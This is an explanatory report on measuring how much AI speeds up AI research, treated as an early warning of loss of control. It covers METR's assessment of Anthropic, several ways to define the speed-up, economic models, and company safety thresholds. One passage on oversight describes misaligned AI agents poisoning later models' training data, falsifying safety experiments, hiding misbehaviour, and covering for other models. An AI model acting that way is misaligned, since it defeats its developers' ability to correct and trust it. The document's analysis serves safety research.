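# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, as an early sign of loss-of-control risk

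## What the multiplier is and why it is used as a warning sign

The acceleration multiplier measures how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. It is the rate of AI progress with AI help, divided by the rate there would have been without that help. A multiplier of 1 means that AI adds nothing to the pace, while 2 means that a developer makes in one year the progress that would otherwise have taken two. AI companies and outside researchers watch the multiplier because a fast enough rise in capability could leave people unable to control the systems they have built, and because they can at least try to measure the pace of progress before that happens.

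METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks with internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mainly because of AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of capability gains. Anthropic based this on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

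### Loss of control and key risk indicators

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems whose actions cause serious harm. Estimates of a hazard's probability usually start with a count of past cases, such as roughly how many warehouses burn in a year, but loss of control has no past cases to count. Autonomous AI agents took part in several hacking incidents in 2026, which The Indian Express mentions in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* as background to METR's work. Those incidents were not loss of control, because people could still shut the agents down.

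More years without a catastrophe would add little evidence either, because the systems keep changing. Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 essay that Claude only suggested code for engineers to copy and paste until 2025, when it began to run code, and that the company's models began to work on their own for longer stretches in 2026. The safety record of a model that could only make suggestions is poor evidence about the safety of one that can act. And since a real loss of control might be irreversible, nobody can wait for a few cases before estimating the rate.

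Risk managers have the same trouble with other rare disasters, and one way they deal with it is to track key risk indicators. A key risk indicator is a quantity that they can measure now, that has a plausible causal link to the harm, and that changes early enough for someone to act. A bank, for example, can track late payments as an early sign of defaults. Key risk indicators are a type of intermediate metric, which stands in for a risk that is too rare to measure directly or can only be measured too late. METR (2025) planned to assess regularly whether the AI industry poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control, using real-world impacts, capability evaluations, extrapolation and information from the companies. The multiplier could be one input to such an assessment.

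To be useful as a warning, an indicator has to trigger while the risk is still small. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold.

### How developers make a frontier model

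A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research behind such models into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. An idea might be a change to the structure of the neural network or a new mix of training data. To test it, a team typically trains one small model with the change and another without it, and keeps the change if it helps. The developer then starts the large training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months while engineers watch for faults and intervene. Finally, the developer evaluates what the finished model can do and what it might do wrong.

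Training compute is the computing power used to train the final model, while experiment compute is what researchers use to test their ideas. A model can improve because the developer uses more training compute, or because better algorithms, data and methods get more out of the same amount. The second kind of improvement is called software progress, and overall progress includes both kinds. Effective compute combines them by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gains from software. A developer that doubles its training compute and halves the compute needed for a given level of capability in the same year has quadrupled its effective compute.

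AI now helps at most of these stages, though unevenly, and most clearly with code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it while the engineer directed and reviewed, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The evidence for the other stages is thinner. AI systems can predict which of two research ideas will do better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), in some cases more accurately than human experts, and they help to chart results and find patterns across experimental runs. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI systems monitor and repair training runs. According to METR's account in The Indian Express, people at Anthropic still controlled the research as of October, and most of the acceleration came from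 their use of AI as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

### The feedback loop

Better models speed up AI research, which brings even better models sooner. Suppose a developer with a fixed number of researchers and chips needs twelve months for each new generation of model when people do all the work. If the current generation lets the researchers work 1.5 times as fast, the next one takes eight months. If that one lets them work twice as fast as they would without AI, the one after it takes six.

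The loop could speed up much more if AI could do a researcher's whole job. Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the nonprofit Forethought Research, estimates in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the top human researchers behind the biggest innovations may number only in the double digits. A company with AI as capable as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies day and night, as long as it had the chips. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a different version of the loop, in which a model generates training data, learns from it, and so gets better at generating training data. The paper calls both versions speculative. A shortage of computing power and the difficulty of fitting new tools into an organisation can both slow the loop, and whether it runs away depends on how strong such limits are.

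The Indian Express defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without any human intervention. The loop of AI helping to build better AI starts long before that, for example with an assistant that saves each engineer a few hours a week.

### From speed to loss of control

Faster AI research brings both the benefits and the dangers of AI sooner. The faster pace is harmful only when other things don't speed up with it.

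Safety work could fall behind when AI research speeds up. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) considers a developer whose software progress halves its training requirements every 12 months. At three times that pace, the requirements halve every 4 months, which gives an eightfold gain in effective compute over a year from better training algorithms alone. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 within a year on constant training compute, but from a much more dangerous starting point. A three-month safety study would span a quarter of a halving at the old pace and three quarters of one at the new pace. Rodriguez likewise argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round of AI helping to build AI leaves less time to verify that a new model is safe before it helps build the next.

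Much of this worry would go away if AI sped up safety research by the same factor, but Chan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it will. Safety is harder to measure than capability, particularly if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour, and researchers cannot easily hand work over to AI when they have no good way to score the result.

People may also understand less of what the company is building. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and having informed control over it, and they call it an oversight gap when the process needs more oversight than it gets. Automated researchers can produce more experiments, code and decisions than people have time to review, and people who no longer work on the code lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. Some errors might be deliberate. Clymer and colleagues describe how AI agents with goals their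 developers never intended could insert harmful material into the training data of later models, falsify a safety experiment, or fail to report bad behaviour in another model they are assigned to check. A system could thus weaken the means of correcting it, or its successors, before anyone tried to use them.

Automation also makes oversight easier, because AI agents leave extensive logs and a developer can monitor them continuously, which no human employee would accept. But Davidson thinks the threat of AI poisoning the development process begins well before AI has much effect on the pace of development. The multiplier may therefore be a late signal of this danger, and a company would benefit from tracking how much work it has handed over to AI as well as how fast it is progressing.

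AI capabilities may also advance faster than the safeguards against them. For example, a model might learn to break into well-defended computers before its developer has defences that could contain it. Clymer and colleagues call this adaptation lag, and they apply the term to governments as well as engineers. When they wrote, in April 2025, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track those that companies were using internally. METR's analysis included three such models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released. Competitors would also find it hard to judge one another's progress. Davidson notes that as long as progress depends on chips, a company that knows roughly how many a rival has can rule out very rapid progress there. Fast software progress removes that reassurance, and companies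 that fear they are behind may take less care.

### A ratio with an unobservable denominator

Written out, the multiplier is

$$M = \frac{\text{rate of AI progress with AI help}}{\text{rate of AI progress without AI help}}$$

where both rates refer to the same developer over the same period. The numerator is hard enough. It requires a scale on which to place models from different years, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, or Anthropic's internal version of it, the AECI. Even then it covers only what benchmarks can test: METR's doubling, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, applies to "well specified tasks".

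Nobody can measure the denominator, which is the pace the same company would have kept over the same months with the same staff, chips and money but no help from AI. People therefore substitute something observable, most often the company's own past. Davidson proposes the pace of 2020 to 2023 as the baseline. METR compared the growth of Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025 with their growth before then and got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio of two observed rates equals the multiplier only if AI gave no help in the earlier period and nothing else changed between the two periods.

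A new invention can make AI capabilities improve faster even if people did all the research behind it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of the four capability measures it examined. It tentatively attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and which improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

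In Anthropic's case, Rodriguez reports, METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. It thought that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. The multiplier depends heavily on that guess. If the earlier pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, and the multiplier is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. If METR had settled on 50%, the same doubling would give a multiplier of about 1.3. Any help AI already gave before October 2025 would raise both figures. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the 80%, so outsiders cannot check it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, wrote in response that AI is speeding up the company's research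 "but it's hard to say exactly how much", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Most of the difficulties with the multiplier arise because its denominator, the pace of research without AI, can't be observed directly. Researchers answering a survey have to imagine that pace. A controlled trial approximates it on a small scale by withholding AI from some tasks, and trend lines are used to extrapolate it from past progress. The pace without AI also becomes harder to imagine over time. If an engineer who has delegated her coding to Claude for a year loses access to it, her output that week will differ from what it would have been at a company that never had Claude.

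### What the multiplier is not

The share of research work that AI does can be high while the multiplier stays near 1. For example, if AI writes all the code but every experiment still has to wait for a free chip, progress barely speeds up. The multiplier can also be high before AI does all the work, which is more worrying. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's overall argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. By October people at Anthropic were still in control of the research, and the pace had roughly doubled.

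People also confuse the multiplier with the length of task that AI can complete alone, perhaps because METR is known for measuring both. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR rates the difficulty of each test task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon describes a model's performance on tests, whereas the multiplier describes a whole research effort. A model with a very long horizon does not speed up research if nobody uses it for research, and doubling the horizon does not double the pace of progress. However, the growth of the horizon from model to model can serve as a measure of the rate of progress in the multiplier's numerator, and Epoch AI used it for one of its four measures.

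Anyone estimating the multiplier must first choose which speed-up to measure, and the choice makes a large difference. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9. They must then set a threshold and a baseline, gather evidence, and decide whether the developer has crossed the threshold, probably before the evidence is complete. Only then can they interpret what crossing it implies for loss of control.

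## Choosing which speed-up to measure

People use "the speed-up from AI" to mean at least four quantities, which can differ widely within one company. Suppose AI lets a company's researchers write code five times as fast, and coding used to take 40% of their time. Under moderate assumptions about everything else, they would do their whole job about 1.5 times as fast, software progress would be about 1.2 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.1 times as fast.

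The 5 in this example is the task speed-up, which is how many times faster a person finishes a given task with AI than without. The 1.5 is researcher uplift, meaning that AI raises a researcher's output across their whole job as much as if they worked 1.5 times faster. The 1.2 is the software-progress multiplier, and the 1.1 is the overall-progress multiplier, which also counts growth in training compute. The numbers shrink at each step because AI speeds up only part of what the next quantity depends on. Researchers do more than code, experiments need chips as well as researchers, and models improve partly because developers train them with more compute.

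### Who uses which quantity

Anthropic's safety threshold and METR's estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled both refer to overall progress, whereas trials that time people on set tasks measure task speed-up.

The scenario *AI 2027*, a detailed story of very rapid AI progress that appeared in April 2025, relies on the software-progress multiplier. Its supplement *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) calls this the "AI R&D progress multiplier" and defines it by comparing two versions of the leading AI project. The first uses AI to improve its algorithms, the second may not use any AI from after 2024, and neither may add much compute. If the second needs five weeks to make the progress that the first makes in one, the multiplier is 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast a multiplier of 5 for AI that can do the best human coder's job, faster and cheaply enough to run many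 copies. They forecast 25 for AI that can do the best human researcher's job in the same way, and 250 for AI vastly better than any researcher. They describe the 5 as a guess and warn that the whole forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, prefers researcher uplift, which he calls labour acceleration, and uses it to describe how capable AI systems are. A "3x AI" helps an AI company as much as having its employees work three times as fast. In this comparison, the company can spend as much on running the AI as it spends on salaries, and employees have some time, perhaps six months, to get used to working with it. Comparing AI with faster humans stops being useful once AI makes human researchers unnecessary, so Greenblatt adds two higher levels. The first is AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive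 task while working at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much, and the second is AI that is far better than people in general.

He prefers labour acceleration because the other multipliers depend on things unrelated to how good the AI is. Two companies with the same AI and the same researcher uplift of 4 could have overall multipliers of 1.7 and 1.5 only because one relies more on growing its training compute. People who disagree about how much chips limit research can still agree that a system is a 3x AI.

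The definition is hard to apply to some current uses of AI. Developers use AI to generate training data and to score the answers of models in training, on a scale that no human staff could match at any plausible speed. If all of this counts, labour acceleration may have been enormous for years. Greenblatt therefore counts only work that employees would otherwise do, or typically do. But an AI system that was mediocre at normal research and superb at mass-producing training environments could then speed up progress a great deal while barely raising measured labour acceleration. One way to address this is to raise the alarm if either labour acceleration or overall progress passes a set level.

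In April 2026, Anthropic reported that staff put their productivity uplift from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about 4, but it did not say what kind of uplift it meant. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt responded by arguing for clear definitions. He estimated that overall progress was running 1.75 times as fast, not far short of Anthropic's threshold of 2, if the 4 meant that the company would have been equally happy to lose its AI and have all its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. His own guess for the uplift was about 1.55, which by the same method gives an overall multiplier of only about 1.2. He said that if he came to believe the 4, he would cut his median estimate for the arrival of what he calls an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3.

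### From a task to a whole job

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show why adding processors speeds up a program only so far, also works for a job. If the tasks that AI helps with used to take a share $p$ of a researcher's time, and AI makes them $k$ times as fast, then

$$\text{researcher uplift} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $k = 5$, the uplift is 1.47. If AI did the coding instantly, the uplift would be only 1.67, because the other 60% of the job would take as long as before.

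In this formula $p$ is the share of time that the tasks took before AI, and it is easy to use today's share by mistake. Suppose an engineer used to spend 16 hours of her 40-hour week coding. With AI the same coding takes 3.2 hours, and she may well spend the 12.8 hours she saves on more coding. Without AI, her new week's work would take 104 hours, 80 for the code and 24 for everything else, so she can truthfully report that she gets through her work 2.6 times as fast. But AI has made her 2.6 times as useful only if the extra code is worth as much as the code she would have written anyway. If the extra code is worth nothing, her uplift is 1. The 1.47 from Amdahl's law applies if she spreads the saved time over her whole job in the old proportions. Greenblatt calls a figure like the 2.6 "current work acceleration", and distinguishes it from labour acceleration partly because people use AI for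 low-value tasks that they would never have done by hand.

Amdahl's law strictly applies only when a job needs its tasks in fixed proportions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) instead lets more of one task make up for less of another, to a degree set by a parameter. If machines took over half of all research tasks at negligible cost, and the researchers moved to the other half, research would go twice as fast with fixed proportions, where Jones's formula reduces to Amdahl's law, and four times as fast with a milder bottleneck (a parameter value of −1). Jones also shows that when machines get slightly better at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by the percentage improvement multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. If machines take a fifth of the budget, making them 10% better speeds up research by about 2%.

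Teams can also change how they work when one task becomes much faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that their superhuman coder speeds up coding about 100 times, and get a multiplier of 5, which is much more than 1.67. Most of that multiplier comes from reorganisation. A team that writes code almost instantly could use all of the company's chips for a while without leaving them idle between experiments. It could also design smaller experiments and catch bugs before they waste a run. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess a factor for each such change and multiply the factors to get 5.8. There is reason to doubt the 5.8, because the same procedure gave them 417 for the superhuman researcher, which they thought was too high. They replaced it with 25, mostly based on small surveys.

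### From researchers to software progress

Researchers need experiment compute to find out which of their ideas work. Economists often describe two inputs that depend on each other like this with a Cobb-Douglas function:

$$\text{rate of software progress} \propto L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is experiment compute. The exponents add up to 1 because, as Greenblatt argues, if everyone worked $X$ times as fast and had $X$ times the experiment compute, research would go $X$ times as fast. If AI multiplies labour by an uplift $u$ and compute stays as it was, the software-progress multiplier is

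$$m = u^{\alpha}$$

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt takes $\alpha$ to be 0.55, so an uplift of 4 gives a software multiplier of about 2.15. He considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give a multiplier between 1.5 and 2.6.

The evidence for any particular exponent is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an informal Slack poll that asked six AI safety researchers how fast their work would go with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of the present speed, which implies an $\alpha$ of nearly 0.8. Because frontier research uses more compute than the respondents' work, Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, and then to about 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. A researcher who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth as much compute per subjective hour of work, so they multiplied 30 by 22% to get a speed-up of about 7. This corresponds to an $\alpha$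 of roughly 0.55, the same as Greenblatt's, but it depends heavily on their own adjustment to the poll result.

The six researchers also estimated how much ten times the compute would speed up the work, and the median was a factor of only 1.18. With a Cobb-Douglas function, if a tenth of the compute cuts the speed to 60%, ten times the compute should raise it by a factor of 1.67. Six answers are weak evidence, but a smaller gain than Cobb-Douglas predicts is what we would expect if neither labour nor compute can easily make up for a shortage of the other.

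A CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") allows for this. With experiment compute unchanged, it gives

$$m = \left[\alpha u^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ sets how well labour can substitute for compute. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, and as it becomes more negative, labour substitutes less well. If $\rho$ is negative, $m$ can never exceed $(1-\alpha)^{1/\rho}$, however large the uplift, because eventually every chip is in use and faster researchers have no compute left to test their ideas. The following values are for $\alpha = 0.5$.

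| $\rho$ | $m$ at an uplift of 10 | $m$ at an uplift of 100 | Upper limit of $m$ | Uplift needed for $m = 2.5$ | Uplift needed for $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | none | 6.3 | 9 |
| −0.25 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 | 8.2 | 14 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | out of reach | out of reach |

At an uplift of 10, the rows are still fairly close together, and we could hardly tell them apart with measurements as rough as today's. At 100, they differ by a factor of five. So a company could fit a Cobb-Douglas function to its experience so far, find that it works well, and still be badly wrong about what happens next. Greenblatt trusts his version only for increases of less than about 30 times.

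Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic already rules out the strong bottlenecks that some economists have proposed, since more labour has sped up progress about twofold without compute limiting it. In the bottom row of the table, software progress could never go more than twice as fast and overall progress could not double, which fits his argument. Davidson adds that compute may still become a bottleneck a little later, which he always thought more plausible.

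### From software to overall progress

Because training compute and software efficiency multiply to give effective compute, their growth rates simply add up. Let $s$ be the share of progress that comes from growing training compute when AI gives no help. If AI speeds up software progress by a factor of $m$ and training compute grows as before, the overall multiplier is

$$M = s + (1-s)m$$

Greenblatt puts $s$ at about a third, and Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at about a half. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the uplift of 1.47 in the opening example gives a software multiplier of 1.21 and an overall multiplier between 1.11 and 1.14.

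Kokotajlo and Lifland had to convert in the other direction, from an overall multiplier to a software multiplier, to use Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*. In March 2024, interviewers for that paper asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, thinking 30 times as fast. The estimates of how much faster overall progress would go ranged from about 1.5 to 20, and averaged about 5 on a logarithmic scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the 5 to get a software multiplier of 10. The formula gives 9 when $s$ is a half, so doubling is a reasonable short cut for large multipliers. Doubling is less accurate for small ones, and would turn an overall multiplier of 2 into a software multiplier of 4 instead of 3.

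The formula also requires separating software from compute, which some algorithms make difficult. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new model design saves 10% in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company that adopts the design while scaling up will record a large software gain, even though the design would have gained it little without the extra compute. The true value of $s$ is then higher than it looks. If $s$ were two thirds, an overall doubling would take a software multiplier of 4. Davidson guesses that the effect is small in practice, because AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months and training runs don't grow enough in that time for it to matter much. He asks the companies to publish the data that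 would show whether this is right.

### Working backwards from a doubling

The overall multiplier is the one that outsiders have some evidence about, so it is natural to start there and ask how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. Rearranging the last formula gives

$$m = \frac{M-s}{1-s}$$

For $M = 2$, the software multiplier is 2.5 if training compute supplies a third of progress and 3 if it supplies half. With a labour exponent of 0.5, researcher uplift is the square of the software multiplier, or about 6 to 9.

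The exponent matters most in this calculation. Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of between 3.7 and 4.8 if the exponent is 0.7, but between 21 and 39 if it is 0.3. This may explain a disagreement over Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40. Greenblatt thought that about 5 would be enough, and he understood the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to require about 8. These formulas give about 40 only with the lowest exponent that Greenblatt finds plausible and the higher value of $s$, or with fairly poor substitution. Anthropic did not publish its reasoning, and Greenblatt suspected that the uplift of 4 it reported observing might not measure labour acceleration.

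Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, did the backward calculation for Anthropic the day after METR published its report. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report and did not see the unredacted version. She starts from an overall doubling and gets a software multiplier of perhaps 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so she squares the range to get a researcher uplift of 4 to 9. She then raises this to perhaps 10 because ideas have become harder to find in the meantime.

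Her allowance for other causes is reasonable. If AI caused 80% of the increase in pace, the overall multiplier is about 1.7, and the same steps give an uplift of roughly 4 to 6.

A more serious problem is that squaring is right only if experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If Anthropic had increased experiment compute in proportion to the uplift, an uplift of 2.5 to 3 would explain the whole doubling. If it had only doubled experiment compute relative to the old trend, the uplift would be between 3.1 and 4.5. The Indian Express quotes METR as saying that faster scaling did not cause the acceleration, but that statement is about training compute and leaves open whether experiment compute rose above its trend.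 More experiment compute would also weaken Davidson's argument against strong bottlenecks, which depends on labour alone having produced the doubling.

Tadepalli calculates that a proportional increase in experiment compute would bring AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Whether to subtract the effect of the extra chips from AI's share depends on why the company used them for experiments. If it did so only because AI had made its researchers faster, then the extra experiment compute is a result of AI help, and the overall multiplier should include its effect. But the uplift that Cotra wants to infer would still be smaller.

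In the last step, from 4–9 to 10, Cotra assumes that every improvement makes the next one harder to find. Suppose research input (labour and compute together) previously had to grow by 50% a year to keep software progress steady. At 2.5 times the old pace, a company uses up 15 months' worth of ideas in six months. The nine extra months of rising difficulty require about 1.36 times as much research input. If experiment compute stays on its trend, labour has to provide the whole increase. With an exponent of 0.5, the uplift must then rise by a factor of 1.36 squared, from 6.3 to between 11 and 12. The 50% is only an illustration, but at that rate a few months at the higher pace can require a correction as large as Cotra's.

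However, progress may recently have become easier. Davidson thinks this caused part of the acceleration, and gives the example of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. To that extent, the same researchers would have got more done even without uplift, so Cotra's correction should be in the opposite direction.

Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic employees reported for their own work. However, the two numbers may measure different quantities, which makes their agreement less meaningful. An employee who estimates how long this week's work would have taken without AI is estimating current work acceleration, which was 2.6 for the engineer whose uplift might have been as low as 1. Cotra also says that values substantially above or below 10 are plausible, and an uplift of 3 or 4 is hard to exclude given what is known about experiment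 compute.

### Working faster and having more workers

Cotra compares a researcher uplift of 10 to a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside, so that people think, read, type and talk ten times as fast. Replacing each researcher with a team of ten would achieve less, because the team would have to coordinate and because many steps in research must wait for the result of the previous one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

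Greenblatt calls these two cases serial and parallel labour acceleration. For the parallel kind, he asks at what $X$ a company with $X$ times the staff and no AI would be as well off as it is with AI, if the new staff had the same mix of skills and already knew the company. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that making everyone 30 times as fast would speed up software progress by a factor of 7, and that then having 30 times as many workers would speed it up by a further factor of only 3, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6. The additional workers could still help by watching experiments and stopping those whose results were already clear, putting more thought into each design, and pursuing research that needs little compute.

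Much of what companies can count about AI is parallel, such as the number of agents running at once, and survey answers can be too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) asked researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, the agents multiply headcount by about 1.7. The compute answer implies a serial uplift of about 1.4 if labour and compute have equal exponents. Both are far below the 12 from Anthropic. Anthropic may have had better models, but the questions also differed. Asking people which colleagues or chips they would give up makes them think about what the agents are worth to them, whereas asking about productivity invites them to think of the tasks on which AI saves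 the most time.

### Which quantity to choose

Task speed-up is the easiest to measure well, because an experimenter can choose the tasks, randomly assign who may use AI, and time everyone. But it is also the least directly related to the risk. A fivefold speed-up in coding may leave overall progress almost unchanged, and any threshold for task speed-up would be crossed either far too early or for the wrong reason.

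The overall multiplier is most directly tied to the risk, since it determines how much time safety researchers and governments have between one level of capability and the next. Outsiders can also estimate the pace of progress from benchmark scores. But the multiplier can only be measured late, because researchers have to work faster for some time before better models appear, and someone must then work out how much of the change is due to AI. A shortage of chips can also keep the multiplier low while AI takes over more of the research.

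The software multiplier bears most directly on whether the feedback loop could run away without more hardware. Estimating it properly requires training comparable models with old and new methods at several scales, and only the developers can do that. Outsiders will mostly have to infer it from the other quantities and a guessed value of $s$ or $\alpha$, and the choice of value can change the answer by half or more.

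Researcher uplift is the best of the four speed-ups for early warning, though it is the hardest to measure because people have to imagine doing their whole job without AI. It rises before overall progress does, doesn't depend on the supply of chips, and shows how close a company is to fully automating research. It is therefore sensible to set the formal threshold on overall progress and watch researcher uplift for signs that the company is approaching it. A developer should publish both, along with the growth of its experiment compute, so that others can check whether the two are consistent. It should also act well before the uplift reaches Cotra's 10. If the labour exponent is as high as 0.7, overall progress could double at an uplift of about 4, or about 2.5 if experiment compute grows along with the uplift.

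## Setting the threshold and the baseline

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set levels of AI-driven research at which the company will take stronger precautions. Anthropic's main level is a doubling of overall progress and OpenAI's highest is a fivefold speed-up, while Google DeepMind gives no number. Outside researchers have proposed other levels, some of which don't depend on the pace of progress.

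### How Anthropic's criterion changed

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks that it first published in 2023. A model would cross the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher or "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

In March 2025 Anthropic split these into two thresholds but kept its numerical definition of the acceleration. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the threshold at an observed or projected one-year increase in the effective compute of the world's most capable model that matched two average years of growth between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year then, from factors of 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3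 for improvements made after the main training run. Because growth compounds, two years' worth is 35 squared, or roughly a thousandfold. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate. Without it, growth would have been about 12-fold a year and the threshold about 140-fold, which is only about 1.4 years of growth at the rate Anthropic assumed.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The company now asked whether a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", and it dropped the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, it had judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

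Some readers thought the new wording might mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. For example, if the baseline were 9-fold growth a year, double the rate would be 81-fold. It also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions. Anthropic (2026) said on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, although the policy's changelog lists "some substantive changes". The changelog is more accurate, because anyone could estimate the old baseline from public data, whereas the new one is hypothetical.

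The wording changed again on 8 July 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a company whose models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost, has crossed the threshold whatever its pace. Otherwise Anthropic looks for a "dramatic acceleration", which has these conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities. The doubling must hold against the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and also against "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has observed without them. Extended means over at least three model generations.
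- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely. In April it was enough that the trend could lead there.

Anthropic added the comparison with its fastest past rate to exclude the case where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose ideas become so hard to find that a company's progress would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it at the old pace. The acceleration multiplier is then 2, which would have met the April criterion but does not meet the July one. Anthropic argues that the slowdown might go on cancelling the speed-up from AI. Excluding this case is reasonable for a warning of runaway progress, since the company's safety researchers have as much time as before. But AI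 is doing much of the research there, so people may understand the work less well, and progress could jump if the other causes eased.

Crossing the threshold also has milder consequences than it did in 2025. Then, Anthropic would have needed, at minimum, security that could stop a state from stealing the model, though it reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent protection. Now, if a risk report covering such a model omits too much for readers to judge the risk, Anthropic must get an outside review of the report. It must also delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. If all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it must match them. Its other plans, including ambitious security projects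 and logs of all critical development work, are public goals. Zvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the February version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and the July version has the same structure.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is at the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, which OpenAI defines as either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation of model improvement taking a fifth as long as in 2024, sustained for several months. At that pace, a generation such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks.

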